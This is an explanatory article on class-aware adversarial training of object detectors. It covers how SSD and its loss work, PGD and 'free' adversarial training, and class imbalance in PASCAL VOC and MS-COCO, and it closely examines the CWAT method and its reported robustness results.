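# Class-aware adversarial training of object detectors and uneven robustness across object classes

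## Object detectors, adversarial training and scores per class

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it, each with a class label (such as "bus" or "person") and a bounding box, the rectangle around the object. Today's detectors are neural networks. A small, deliberately computed change to the pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, can ruin their output, as it can for networks that classify whole images. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, Zhang and Wang (2019) show this effect on a standard detector, which misses some objects, mislabels others, and reports chairs and potted plants that aren't there.

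Adversarial training is the main defence. The developer perturbs the training images within a fixed limit, choosing perturbations that raise the model's loss, and trains the model on the result. This partly protects detectors, but unevenly across classes. Under attack, the same detector can keep much of its accuracy on cars and very little on cows. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (Chen, Kung and Chen, 2021) proposes class-aware adversarial training, which is meant to make the protection more even by weighting the classes in the attack. Judging whether it works requires knowing which terms make up a detector's loss and how to score a detector on each class separately.

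### What SSD outputs and what its loss adds up

Chen and colleagues ran their experiments on SSD, the single-shot detector that Liu, Anguelov and colleagues (2015) introduced in *SSD*. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may hold an object and then classifies each region. SSD instead uses a fixed set of default boxes in several sizes and shapes, placed on several grids from fine to coarse. An image of 300 × 300 pixels has 8,732 default boxes. For each box, the network outputs a score per class, including an extra "background" class, and four offsets that adjust the box's centre, width and height to fit the object better.

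Most of these boxes contain no object, and those that do often overlap, so SSD filters them. It first drops every box with a score below 0.01. Then, within each class, it removes any box that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring one, a step called non-maximum suppression. Finally, it keeps at most 200 detections per image.

Training requires a rule for matching default boxes to objects. The rule uses overlap, the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. SSD first matches each real object to the default box that overlaps it most, even if the overlap is small. It then matches every default box whose overlap with some object exceeds 0.5. One object can therefore have several matched boxes. In Liu and colleagues' illustration, a cat has two and a dog has one. All other boxes count as background.

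The loss then takes this form, with $N$ the number of matched default boxes in the image:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(l_{cls}(i) + l_{reg}(i)\big)$$

The classification term $l_{cls}$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is close to zero for a confident correct answer and has no upper limit. The box-regression term $l_{reg}$ compares the four predicted offsets with the offsets that would fit the object exactly, and it grows in proportion to the error once the error is large. The sum is over boxes, so an object with six matched boxes adds six pairs of terms, while an object with one matched box adds only one pair.

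This formula, as Chen and colleagues print it, leaves out the background. The classification part of the original formula by Liu and colleagues has a second sum, over unmatched boxes, which penalises the network for detecting objects where there are none. Since there are thousands of such boxes, SSD keeps only those with the highest loss, at most three for each matched box.

### Projected gradient descent

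Let $x$ be the image, $\delta$ the perturbation and $\theta$ the network's weights. Attacks usually have a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the most that any pixel value may change. Most work on detectors uses $\epsilon = 8$ on the 0 to 255 scale. The attacker looks for the $\delta$ within this budget that maximizes the loss. Finding it exactly is impractical, so the attacker increases the loss step by step.

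The simplest climb is a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign for each pixel, and moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point within the budget and repeats a smaller step of size $\alpha$:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon}\big(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta}\mathcal{L})\big)$$

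The "projection" in PGD is the clipping, which returns any pixel that a step has moved past the budget to the limit. PGD-10 takes ten such steps. Despite the word "descent" in its name, the attack increases the loss. Because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, multiplying the whole loss by a positive constant does not change the attack. Dividing by $N$ therefore has no effect for a single image, where $N$ is constant. The relative size of the terms inside the sum does affect the attack, because it determines which way each pixel moves.

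Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, tried four attack step sizes and found $\epsilon/4$ the most damaging, while earlier papers on detectors had tested their defences with $\alpha = \epsilon$. The smaller step may do more damage because it allows finer adjustments. With a budget of 8 and a start at zero, steps of 8 can only change a pixel by −8, 0 or 8. Steps of 2 also allow values in between.

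### Training on the attack, and the "free" shortcut

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_{\infty}\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $y$ stands for the correct labels and boxes. The inner maximisation is the attack on the current model, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. This method needs justification because the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights change. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the paper behind PGD-based training, appeals to Danskin's theorem. For continuously differentiable functions, the theorem implies that the gradient of the loss at the worst-case perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. PGD finds only an approximate worst case, so the theorem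 doesn't guarantee that the method works, but the adversarial loss fell consistently in that paper's experiments.

Each PGD step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, so training with $K$ steps takes roughly $K+1$ times the computation of normal training, according to *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019). *Fast is better than free* (2020) rounds this to $K$ times. Training on FGSM alone takes less computation but tends to produce models that withstand one-step attacks and fail against PGD. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting.

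"Free" adversarial training, the method of Shafahi and colleagues, avoids most of the extra computation by getting the gradients for the weights and the pixels from the same backward pass. It computes both on the perturbed minibatch (the small group of images used for one update). It then updates the weights to lower the loss and the perturbation to raise it, using a signed step of size $\epsilon$ for the perturbation and clipping it back to the perturbation budget. It repeats this $m$ times on the same minibatch before moving on, and divides the number of epochs by $m$ so that the total number of updates stays the same. Each new minibatch starts with the perturbation left over from the previous one.

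On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, Shafahi and colleagues trained a classifier this way with $m = 8$ in 785 minutes, and it classified 46.8% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack. A classifier trained with seven-step PGD took 5,418 minutes and reached 45.8%, though its accuracy on clean images was slightly higher. For detection, Li and colleagues found that "free" training of Faster R-CNN with $m = 4$ was about as robust as full ten-step PGD training under every attack they tried, and clearly more robust than with $m = 2$. Chen and colleagues also set $m = 4$ in their fast version. "Free" training is still used for classifiers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trains its robust models with it, and *SORA* (2026) includes it as a baseline.

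### Attacks on one half of the loss

A detector's loss has a classification part and a localisation part, and an attacker can target either. The classification attack, $A_{cls}$, runs PGD on the classification loss alone, and the localisation attack, $A_{reg}$, runs it on the box-regression loss alone. Zhang and Wang found that each attack also damages the other task, because the two tasks share a base network, but that the two gradients differ in size and often in direction. They suspected that this conflict would weaken an attack on the summed loss. Their method, MTD, therefore makes two perturbed copies of each training image by taking a single signed step on the classification loss for one and on the localisation loss for the other. It then computes the detector's total loss on both copies and trains on the one with the higher total.

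In their experiments, the detector trained with MTD had a mean average precision (explained below) of 29.1% under the classification attack, against 18.3% for unweighted adversarial training, whose attack maximises the ordinary loss. But when Li and colleagues trained SSD both ways and attacked it with smaller steps, MTD scored slightly lower than unweighted training, at 19.6% against 20.7%. Li and colleagues also define MTD's objective differently, taking the larger of the two losses for each object rather than for the whole image, so the two papers may not be comparing quite the same method. Chen and colleagues set out to beat MTD, but unweighted training is the more informative comparison for isolating the effect of class weights.

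### Average precision and the class gap

The standard score for detection is average precision (AP), computed for one class at a time. Ordinary accuracy does not suit detection because a detector can return any number of boxes. To compute AP for buses, one sorts all the boxes that the detector labels "bus" across the test set by confidence. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a real bus by at least some threshold and no more confident box has already been matched to that bus. Going down the list, one tracks precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of all real buses found so far). AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A detector gets a high AP by finding most of the buses and ranking its mistakes low.

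Nearly all robustness results on detectors use AP at an overlap threshold of 0.5. The stricter MS-COCO convention averages AP over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Mean average precision (mAP) is the unweighted mean of AP over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Some papers report these scores as fractions and others as percentages, such as 0.317 or 31.7% for the same result.

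Robust AP and robust mAP are AP and mAP measured on images under attack, and they mean little without a description of that attack. The original paper on AARD, a detector defence from 2022, reports 41.5% under $A_{cls}$. Li and colleagues tested the released model at the same attack budget, changed only the step size, and got 0.7%, lower than the 1.3% for a detector with no defence.

A mean can also hide which classes a defence protects. Three measures describe the class gap: the AP of the worst class, the range (best class minus worst class) and the standard deviation of AP over the classes. Suppose there are three classes and three detectors, with these invented robust APs in per cent:

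| Detector | Bus | Dog | Chair | Robust mAP | Worst class | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 30 | 28 | 30 | 28 | 4 | 1.6 |
| B | 55 | 30 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 50 | 20.4 |
| C | 12 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 1.6 |

Detectors A and B have the same robust mAP, but B is nearly useless for chairs under attack. Detector C shows why the range and standard deviation can mislead. Both are the same as for A, but only because C does badly on every class. A method can also narrow the range by lowering AP on the best classes without improving the weakest one, so worst-class AP should be checked as well. The range is also less informative when there are many classes, because it depends on only two of them.

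Object detectors score unevenly across classes even without an attack. Liu and colleagues report a clean mAP of 74.3% for SSD on the PASCAL VOC test set, with class scores ranging from 47.6% on bottles to 86.1% on cats, a range of 38.5 points and a standard deviation of about 11. A gap between classes under attack was therefore not necessarily caused by the attack or the adversarial training.

### PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO

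PASCAL VOC has 20 everyday classes, from aeroplane to TV monitor. Under the usual "07+12" protocol, researchers train on the combined 2007 and 2012 images (16,551 images with 40,058 objects, or about 2.4 per image) and test on 4,952 images from 2007. MS-COCO is larger and harder, with 80 classes. Researchers train on its 2017 training set of 118,287 images and test on its validation set of 5,000. COCO images tend to contain more objects from more classes, and the objects tend to be smaller. In both datasets, some classes appear far more often than others.

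In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the same kind of SSD detector reaches 75.2% mAP on clean images from VOC but only 45.1% on those from COCO, so there is less accuracy to defend on COCO. They attack both datasets with a budget of 8. Li and colleagues use a budget of 8 on VOC but 4 on COCO, so the two groups' COCO scores are not directly comparable.

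## How a numerous class comes to dominate the attack and the training

A class can account for much of a detector's loss because an image contains many objects of that class, because many images in the dataset contain it, or because it is hard to recognise. The number of its objects in an image affects the attack, because PGD computes each image's perturbation from the objects in that image. The number of images containing the class affects the network's weights, which training adjusts over the whole dataset. Difficulty affects both, because it raises the loss of each box.

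The review *Imbalance Problems in Object Detection* (2019) similarly distinguishes imbalance in a dataset from imbalance in a batch. For example, people are over-represented in COCO as a whole but can be a minority in a particular batch. The review also covers the much larger imbalance between objects and background.

### Class counts in PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO

People are by far the largest class in VOC. Everingham and Winn (2007), in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit*, count 4,690 people among 12,608 objects in the training and validation images. For the later images, Everingham and Winn (2012), in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2012 (VOC2012) Development Kit*, count 8,566 among 27,450. Both counts leave out objects that the annotators marked as difficult. Adding them gives the 07+12 training set:

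| Class | Objects | Share of all objects | Images with the class | Objects per such image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 13,256 | 33.1% | 6,095 | 2.2 |
| Car | 3,267 | 8.2% | 1,874 | 1.7 |
| Chair | 3,152 | 7.9% | 1,564 | 2.0 |
| Bottle | 1,764 | 4.4% | 950 | 1.9 |
| Cat | 1,593 | 4.0% | 1,417 | 1.1 |
| Sheep | 1,070 | 2.7% | 421 | 2.5 |
| Sofa | 814 | 2.0% | 736 | 1.1 |

People appear in 37% of the images, and there are 16 times as many people as sofas, the class with the fewest objects. Sheep appear in the fewest images but have the most objects per image. They can therefore dominate the attack on a photograph of a flock while having little effect on the weights the network learns from the whole dataset.

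On clean images, the SSD of Liu and colleagues does worst on bottles and best on cats, although the two classes are about equally numerous, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference. *Imbalance Problems in Object Detection* cites a study in which the class with the fewest examples had one of the best scores, and says it is still unknown why some classes do worse than others. Classifiers trained on equal numbers of images per class also show gaps between classes under attack.

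*Microsoft COCO* (2014), the paper that introduced the COCO dataset, reports 2.5 million objects in 328,000 images; 82 of the 91 categories have more than 5,000 objects each. The GitHub user thelcrysis published an unofficial count for the 80 categories that detectors use, but didn't say which part of the dataset it covers. The total is about 860,000 objects, of which 262,464 (30.5%) are people. Cars come second with 43,866, and hair driers come last with 197.

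Despite these figures, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023) call both datasets "well-balanced" in *Balanced Classification*. They compare them with LVIS, which has 1,203 classes, some of which appear in fewer than ten images. COCO images are more crowded than VOC images, though. According to *A systematic study of the foreground-background imbalance problem in deep learning* (2023), 40% of COCO's categories have more than two objects per image, presumably counting only images where the category appears. Only 15% of VOC's classes do (people, sheep and chairs).

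### An image with 60 boxes for people

Suppose an image shows ten people, a dog and a bottle, and SSD matches 60 default boxes to the people, 6 to the dog and 2 to the bottle. If every box has the same loss, the people account for 88% of the total loss, the dog 9% and the bottle 3%. A perturbation that raises the people's loss by 5% increases the total as much as one that raises the bottle's by 150%.

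Chen and colleagues attack every matched box, not only the best-fitting one for each object, and their attack loss also includes some background boxes. SSD allows at most three background boxes per matched box, so the example would have up to 204, and the people's share of the full classification loss would be below 88%.

Chen and colleagues argue that a numerous class can dominate the attack in this way and leave other objects intact. They support this with example images in which an attack on the ordinary loss leaves some objects correctly detected, while their class-weighted attack affects the objects more evenly. They don't measure how much each class contributes to the loss or gradient.

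### A single object with a very high loss

A single object can also dominate, because cross-entropy, the classification loss, has no upper limit. A box has a loss of about 0.1 when the detector gives its correct class a probability of 0.9, and about 13.8 when that probability is 0.000001. If the two bottle boxes in the example reach 13.8 while all other matched boxes stay at 0.1, the bottle contributes about 80% of the matched boxes' classification loss and the people about 18%. Chen and colleagues cap the losses because the loss of one object "might go to infinity".

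But PGD follows the gradient, and the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the network's raw scores is bounded. Qi and colleagues give the gradient for the correct class's score as $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability of that class. Its size is 0.1 for a box at $p = 0.9$ and almost exactly 1 for a box at $p = 0.000001$. By this measure, the bottle's two boxes contribute 2.0 in total, the dog's boxes 0.6 and the people's boxes 6.0, so the people still supply 70% of the total. The loss values therefore exaggerate how much a single object can dominate the attack, although the gradient at the pixels also depends on the rest of the network.

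An uncapped loss can still waste much of the attack on objects the detector already misclassifies. The bottle is one of these, so raising its loss from 5 to 14 does little further damage to the detector's output. Yet each of its boxes still influences the attack at close to full strength, ten times as much as each box for the people, whom the detector still classifies correctly.

### What the signed step changes

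PGD's signed step cancels the overall scale of the loss and many differences in weight between classes. This is an inference from the PGD formula, and Chen and colleagues neither make it nor test it. The table applies it to the same image, assuming for simplicity that each box pulls on a pixel with a strength of 1, 0 or −1. The last column shows the result when the people's boxes have a tenth of their original weight.

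| Pixel | People | Dog | Bottle | Step at equal weights | Step with people at one tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes agree | +60 | +6 | +2 | Up | Up |
| People against the others | +60 | −6 | −2 | Up | Down |
| Only the bottle responds | 0 | 0 | −2 | Down | Down |

Loss weights change the attack only at pixels where the objects' gradients conflict, and only if the weights are large enough to flip the sign of their sum. PGD moves a pixel that affects only the bottle by the full step size, even though the gradient there is small. It may therefore attack a bottle in an empty corner almost as strongly as if there were no people in the image. A bottle in someone's hand is more likely to get whatever perturbation raises the loss for that person.

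The 60 boxes can also push the same pixel in opposite directions. If 35 push its value up and 25 push it down, the people's total is 10 instead of 60, and the dog and the bottle together almost match it. Boxes on the same person probably push in the same direction more often than boxes on different people, but that is also a guess.

The benefit of class weights in the attack depends on how often the classes conflict. Zhang and Wang found conflicts between the classification and localisation gradients, which makes conflicts between classes plausible but doesn't show how common they are.

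### From the attack to the network's weights

Chen and colleagues update the weights using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, without the signed step used in the attack. Larger gradients move the weights further, so the number of boxes affects the weight update more directly than it affects the attack.

Boxes of a numerous class also lower the scores of other classes. In the formula of Qi and colleagues, a box labelled "person" lowers the score for "bottle" in proportion to the probability the network gives "bottle" in that box. Suppose this probability is 2% on each of the 60 person boxes and 50% on each of the two bottle boxes. The person boxes then lower the bottle score by 60 × 0.02 = 1.2, and the bottle boxes raise it by 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. Because the boxes share most of the network's weights, bottle scores tend to fall overall.

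Qi and colleagues consider this suppression one of two causes of poor detection of rare classes. The other is a lack of variety, since a few examples cover few of the forms that a class's objects can take. Larger weights on the loss can counter the suppression but can't supply new examples.

In adversarial training, the imbalance in the attack may add to the imbalance in the weight update. If the perturbations mainly target people, the network trains on few bottles perturbed in ways that harm bottle detection, so it learns little about resisting such perturbations. This is the reason for weighting classes in the attack.

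It's less clear that balance within a batch matters much, even without an attack. *Imbalance Problems in Object Detection* describes a method that samples boxes so that each batch represents all classes equally. The method brought no significant improvement, and the review leaves open whether imbalance in a batch biases learning at all.

### A loss that counts boxes and a score that counts classes

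Each of VOC's 20 classes counts for 5% of mAP, but people make up 33% of the objects in the training set. On COCO, each class counts for 1.25%, and people make up about 30% of the objects. A detector can therefore reduce its training loss considerably by getting better at detecting people, but gain little mAP.

Cho and Krähenbühl (2023), in *Long-tail Detection with Effective Class-Margins*, start from this mismatch and derive a loss that is closer to mAP. They define the detection error as 1 − mAP, which is the average of $1 - AP_c$ over all classes $c$. Average precision is hard to optimise directly because it depends on the ranking of all detections at once. They therefore relate it to a simpler quantity, the ranking error $R_c$. This is the probability that a random box without an object of class $c$ gets a higher score for that class than a random box with one. If there are $\alpha_c$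 such negative boxes for every positive box, then

$$1 - AP_c \le \min\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}\,\alpha_c R_c},\ \ 1 - \tfrac{8}{9}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + 2\alpha_c R_c}\right)$$

The AP in this formula doesn't measure how well the boxes fit. For rare classes $\alpha_c$ is large, so the same ranking error can lower AP much more. With a ranking error of 0.001, the bound allows AP to fall by up to 8 points for a class with 10 negatives per positive, and by up to 70 points for a class with 1,000.

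The next step replaces the ranking with a yes-or-no decision for each box and adds a margin, meaning that the score has to clear a stricter threshold than usual. Learning theory allows for larger errors on new images when a class has few training examples, and a wider margin offsets this. With $n_c$ positive and $n_{\neg c}$ negative examples, the best margins are

$$\gamma_c^{+} = \frac{n_{\neg c}^{1/4}}{n_c^{1/4} + n_{\neg c}^{1/4}}, \qquad \gamma_c^{-} = 1 - \gamma_c^{+}$$

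If positives and negatives are equally numerous, both margins are 0.5 and the threshold does not change. With 10,000 negatives per positive, the threshold moves to 0.91.

The effective class-margin loss builds these thresholds into ordinary cross-entropy. It replaces the probability for class $c$, computed from the raw score $f$, with

$$\hat{s}_c = \frac{e^{f}/\gamma_c^{+}}{e^{f}/\gamma_c^{+} + e^{-f}/\gamma_c^{-}}$$

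For the class with 10,000 negatives per positive, a raw score of 0 now gives a probability of 0.09 instead of 0.5. The lower probability raises the loss on the class's positive boxes and lowers it on the negative ones, which counteracts suppression by more numerous classes.

The correction is mild because it depends only on the fourth root of the counts. If one class has 16 times as many negatives per positive as another, the ratio between its two margins is only twice the other class's ratio. By contrast, class-wise adversarial training divides each class's loss by its number of boxes in the image, so a class with a sixteenth as many boxes as another gets 16 times the weight per box.

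On LVIS, Cho and Krähenbühl compared their loss with focal loss, a common loss that gives more weight to hard boxes, using the one-stage detector ATSS. On a short training schedule, the new loss raised AP on rare classes (those in fewer than ten images) from 8.6% to 15.8%, and mAP from 22.1% to 24.5%. With twice as much training, the gain on rare classes shrank to 2.1 points, and AP on frequent classes fell slightly, from 31.8% to 31.3%.

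Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector that also outlines each object, did better on both rare and frequent classes with a correction for class counts than with ordinary cross-entropy. Its AP for the outlines rose from 10.6% to 19.7% on rare classes and from 29.1% to 31.1% on frequent ones. Correcting for class counts can thus help rare classes with little or no harm to frequent ones, though longer training may achieve part of the same gain.

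All of these scores are for clean images. The theory assumes that training and test images come from the same distribution, so it would apply to adversarial training only if the attack at test time resembled the one used in training. The loss also corrects only for how numerous each class is, so it would do little about a gap like the one between bottles and cats.

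## Class-wise adversarial training step by step

Cho and Krähenbühl's loss corrects for how common each class is in the whole dataset. Chen and colleagues instead change the attack on each training image, using only the objects in that image. They build up their method in three versions. Task-oriented training (TOAT) limits how much the classification loss and the box-regression loss can each contribute to the attack. Object-wise training (OWAT) applies that limit to every object separately. Class-wise training (CWAT) keeps the per-object limit and gives every class in the image the same total weight.

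### Capping the losses

The caps come from work on universal perturbations, which are single patterns of pixel changes that fool a classifier on many different images. An attacker finds one by maximising the average loss over those images, and caps each image's loss so that one image with a very large loss can't dominate the average. The objects in one photograph also share a single perturbation, so Chen and colleagues cap each object's loss in the same way.

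TOAT caps each task's loss for the image as a whole:

$$\min\{\mathcal{L}_{cls},\beta_{cls}\}+\min\{\mathcal{L}_{reg},\beta_{reg}\}$$

The attack maximises this sum with one perturbation. MTD instead makes a separate perturbation for each task, and Chen and colleagues object that a perturbation made for one task may do little damage to the other.

OWAT moves the cap inside the sum:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\min\{l_{cls}(i),\beta\}+\min\{l_{reg}(i),\beta\}\Big)$$

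Although OWAT is called "object-wise", $i$ runs over the matched default boxes, as in SSD's ordinary loss. OWAT therefore stops any single box from contributing too much loss, but it doesn't correct for some classes having more boxes than others. In the image from the previous section, the loss still includes 60 boxes for people, 6 for the dog and 2 for the bottle.

### What a cap of 6 means

Chen and colleagues set all the caps to 6. The classification loss reaches 6 when the probability for the correct class falls to $e^{-6}$, or about 0.0025. Below that probability, the capped loss is constant, so its gradient is zero and the box no longer influences the classification part of the attack.

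In the previous section's example, the two bottle boxes have a probability of 0.000001, far below the cap's threshold of 0.0025. With the cap, they don't influence the attack through the classification loss, so it can concentrate on the people and the dog. If a later step raises the bottle's probability above 0.0025, its boxes influence the attack again.

This cap takes effect rather late, because SSD discards any detection with a score below 0.01, which corresponds to a loss of about 4.6. Between 4.6 and 6, the attack is still working on boxes that the detector would no longer report as bottles. Chen and colleagues don't say how many boxes reach the cap during training. If very few do, OWAT is almost the same as unweighted adversarial training.

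A cap of 6 means something different for the box-regression loss, which isn't based on a probability. With the usual smooth L1 loss, a box reaches 6 when each of its four offsets is wrong by 2 in SSD's units. There is no particular reason to expect the cap to be equally strict for both tasks.

### Averaging within each class

CWAT takes the capped losses from OWAT, averages them within each class, and then averages over the classes in the image:

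$$\mathcal{L}'_{C}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{j=1}^{n_c}\Big(\min\{l_{cls}(j),\beta\}+\min\{l_{reg}(j),\beta\}\Big)$$

$C$ is the number of classes present in the image, $n_c$ is the number of matched boxes of class $c$, and $j$ runs over those boxes. The class-wise attack (CWA) is PGD on this loss. For the example image, again assuming that every box has the same loss, the weights are:

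| Class | Matched boxes | Share of ordinary loss | Share of class-wise loss | Weight of one box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 88% | 33% | 1/180 |
| Dog | 6 | 9% | 33% | 1/18 |
| Bottle | 2 | 3% | 33% | 1/6 |

One bottle box now has as much weight as 30 person boxes, which is enough to reverse the attack at some pixels. Suppose all the person boxes pull a pixel up and all the dog and bottle boxes pull it down. Under the ordinary loss, 60 boxes pull up and 8 pull down, so the pixel moves up. Under the class-wise loss, the person class has one third of the weight and the other two classes have two thirds, so the pixel moves down.

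In their abstract, Chen and colleagues describe dividing by the number of objects of each class, but the formula divides by the number of matched boxes. As a result, CWAT keeps classes with more boxes from outweighing other classes, but within a class, objects with more matched boxes still get more weight. If one sheep has twelve matched boxes and another has one, the first gets twelve thirteenths of the weight for sheep.

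The weights also depend entirely on which classes appear in the image. Without the dog, the bottle's share in the example would rise from a third to a half. In a photograph that shows only people, the person class gets all the weight. Averaging within each image can cancel the effect of several people in one photograph, but it can't correct for people appearing in about 8 times as many VOC training images as sofas do.

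The attack also uses background boxes, but the formula has no term for them. *Supplemental Materials for Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* gives their number only as "a certain percentage" of the unmatched boxes and does not specify their weight. If background counted as a fourth class in the example, each class would have a quarter of the weight instead of a third. If these boxes kept their ordinary weight, they could make up a large part of the attack.

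The supplement also describes matched boxes as those that overlap a real object by more than 0.5, and doesn't mention the best-fitting box that SSD adds for each object. If the attack leaves that box out, an object that no default box overlaps by more than 0.5 would not be attacked as an object. The supplement probably omits the box only for brevity.

### The training loop

The fast version of CWAT builds on the "free" adversarial training of Shafahi and colleagues, with $m = 4$ passes over each minibatch. Each pass goes like this:

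1. Add the current perturbation to the images and compute the gradient of the class-wise loss $\mathcal{L}'_C$ with respect to the perturbation.
2. On the same perturbed images, compute the gradient of a loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the weights, and update the weights.
3. Move each pixel of the perturbation by the full budget of 8, up or down according to the sign of the gradient from step 1.
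4. Clip the perturbation so that no pixel has changed by more than 8.

If one pixel's perturbation starts at 0 and the gradient points up twice and then down twice, the perturbation goes to 8, stays at 8 because of the clipping, falls to 0 and ends at −8. Since the detector's weights change before the perturbation does, the four weight updates use values of 0, 8, 8 and 0. The final value of −8 carries over to the next minibatch, which contains different images. So in every minibatch after the first, the first of the four weight updates uses a perturbation that the algorithm computed for the previous minibatch's images, with class weights that also came from those images.

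As printed, step 1 averages the gradient over the whole minibatch, which would produce a single perturbation for all its images. This is probably a notation error, because Chen and colleagues describe one perturbation per image elsewhere, and Shafahi and colleagues average only the gradient for the weights.

### Does the class weighting reach the weight update?

Steps 1 and 2 use different symbols for the loss. The perturbation is computed from $\mathcal{L}'_C$, the class-wise loss, but the weight update uses a plain $\mathcal{L}$. Chen and colleagues use plain $\mathcal{L}$ for the ordinary detection loss, the task-capped loss and the object-capped loss, none of which averages within classes. As printed, then, the algorithm balances the classes only when it computes the attack, and the 60 person boxes still account for 88% of the matched-box loss that updates the network.

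The text of the paper, however, suggests that the class-weighted loss is also used to update the detector's weights. Chen and colleagues describe adversarial training "based on the class weighted loss" and claim that it balances the influence of each class during training. Their formulas for TOAT and OWAT also use the same loss for the inner maximisation and the outer minimisation. On this reading, the bottle would account for a third of the matched-box loss in the weight update as well.

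A few things favour the algorithm as printed:

- The supplement counts two backward passes per update, one for the attack and one for the weights. With the same loss in both places a single pass would be enough, as in the original "free" method.
- Li and colleagues, who reimplemented CWAT, describe the class weights as part of how it generates the perturbed images.
- Caps make less sense in a weight update. A box above the cap has no gradient, so the network would learn nothing from the boxes it gets most wrong.

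None of this is conclusive, and there is no official code to check it against. Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), who introduced the AARD defence in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, say in their code repository that the source code for CWAT isn't available, and provide their own version.

If the detector's parameters are updated using the ordinary loss, the training loss has no class weights, so a disappointing result for CWAT is little evidence about whether they would help there. Class weights in the attack can help only indirectly, by producing training images in which the bottle has been attacked properly.

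### Results on VOC

For their main experiments, Chen and colleagues used SSD with 300 × 300 pixel images and VGG-16 as the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features. They took a detector trained on clean images and continued training it under attack with a budget of 8. In 2021 they tested this detector against PGD-10 with the same budget and the large steps that Li and colleagues later found less damaging. The scores below, all mAP in per cent, are therefore probably too high by current standards.

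| Training on VOC | Clean | $A_{cls}$ | $A_{reg}$ | Class-wise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.2 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| MTD-fast | 46.6 | 22.1 | 35.1 | 18.2 |
| TOAT | 43.0 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 19.7 |
| OWAT | 51.8 | 22.9 | 37.2 | 20.3 |
| CWAT | 51.3 | 22.4 | 36.7 | 19.9 |

MTD-fast is Chen and colleagues' own version of MTD, sped up with "free" training. CWAT beats it in every column, although by only 0.3 points under the classification attack. But CWAT is slightly behind OWAT in every column, including under the class-wise attack CWAT trains on. The differences between CWAT and OWAT are about half a point, and the paper gives only one score per setting, with no measure of variation between runs, so these results don't show that averaging within classes either helps or hurts.

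In the paper's VOC comparison, a detector trained on the classification attack alone scores highest under $A_{cls}$, at 23.6%. That score may come from Zhang and Wang's original experiments, since Chen and colleagues include some of those results.

Class weights do seem to change the attack, even though PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient. On the detector trained with OWAT, mAP is 22.9% under the object-wise attack and 20.3% under the class-wise attack. By their formulas, these attacks differ only in the averaging within classes. It makes sense that the class-wise attack lowers mAP more, because mAP also gives every class the same weight.

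Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit on VOC to the small number of classes per image. Their explanation follows from the formula. When an image contains only one class, the class-wise loss is the object-wise loss divided by a constant, which does not affect PGD. The two attacks are therefore identical if background boxes are ignored. VOC images contain few objects, so single-class images must be common.

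Chen and colleagues also tested DAG, an older attack that pushes the detector's predictions towards chosen wrong labels, but the results are not very informative because their version of the attack was probably weak. CWAT scores 50.3% under DAG, almost as much as on clean images, and even the standard detector still scores 29.1%. Dong and colleagues ran DAG for 150 steps and brought a standard SSD down to 4.9%.

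Dong and colleagues also put published results for MTD and CWAT in the same table, where MTD has 29.1% under $A_{cls}$ and CWAT has 22.4%. The two scores come from different implementations and perhaps from attacks of different strength, so the gap is not clear evidence that MTD is better. The 29.1% is Zhang and Wang's own figure. Chen and colleagues got 22.1% for MTD, but they had to reimplement it without knowing how many PGD steps its training used.

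### Results on COCO

| Training on COCO | Clean | $A_{cls}$ | $A_{reg}$ | Class-wise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| MTD-fast | 24.2 | 13.0 | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| TOAT | 18.2 | 9.8 | 12.3 | 7.4 |
| OWAT | 21.1 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 7.4 |
| CWAT | 23.7 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 9.2 |

On COCO, CWAT scores best under all three attacks. The comparison with OWAT is the most useful because it isolates the effect of averaging within classes. CWAT beats OWAT by 4.2 points under the classification attack ($A_{cls}$), 1.5 under the localisation attack and 1.8 under the class-wise attack. It beats MTD-fast by only 1.2 points under the classification attack.

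Some of CWAT's lead over OWAT could come from its being a better detector overall, since it also scores 2.6 points higher on clean images. But that can't explain the whole lead, because under $A_{cls}$ CWAT keeps 60% of its clean mAP, compared with 47% for OWAT. MTD-fast, which has the best clean score of the four robust detectors, keeps 54%.

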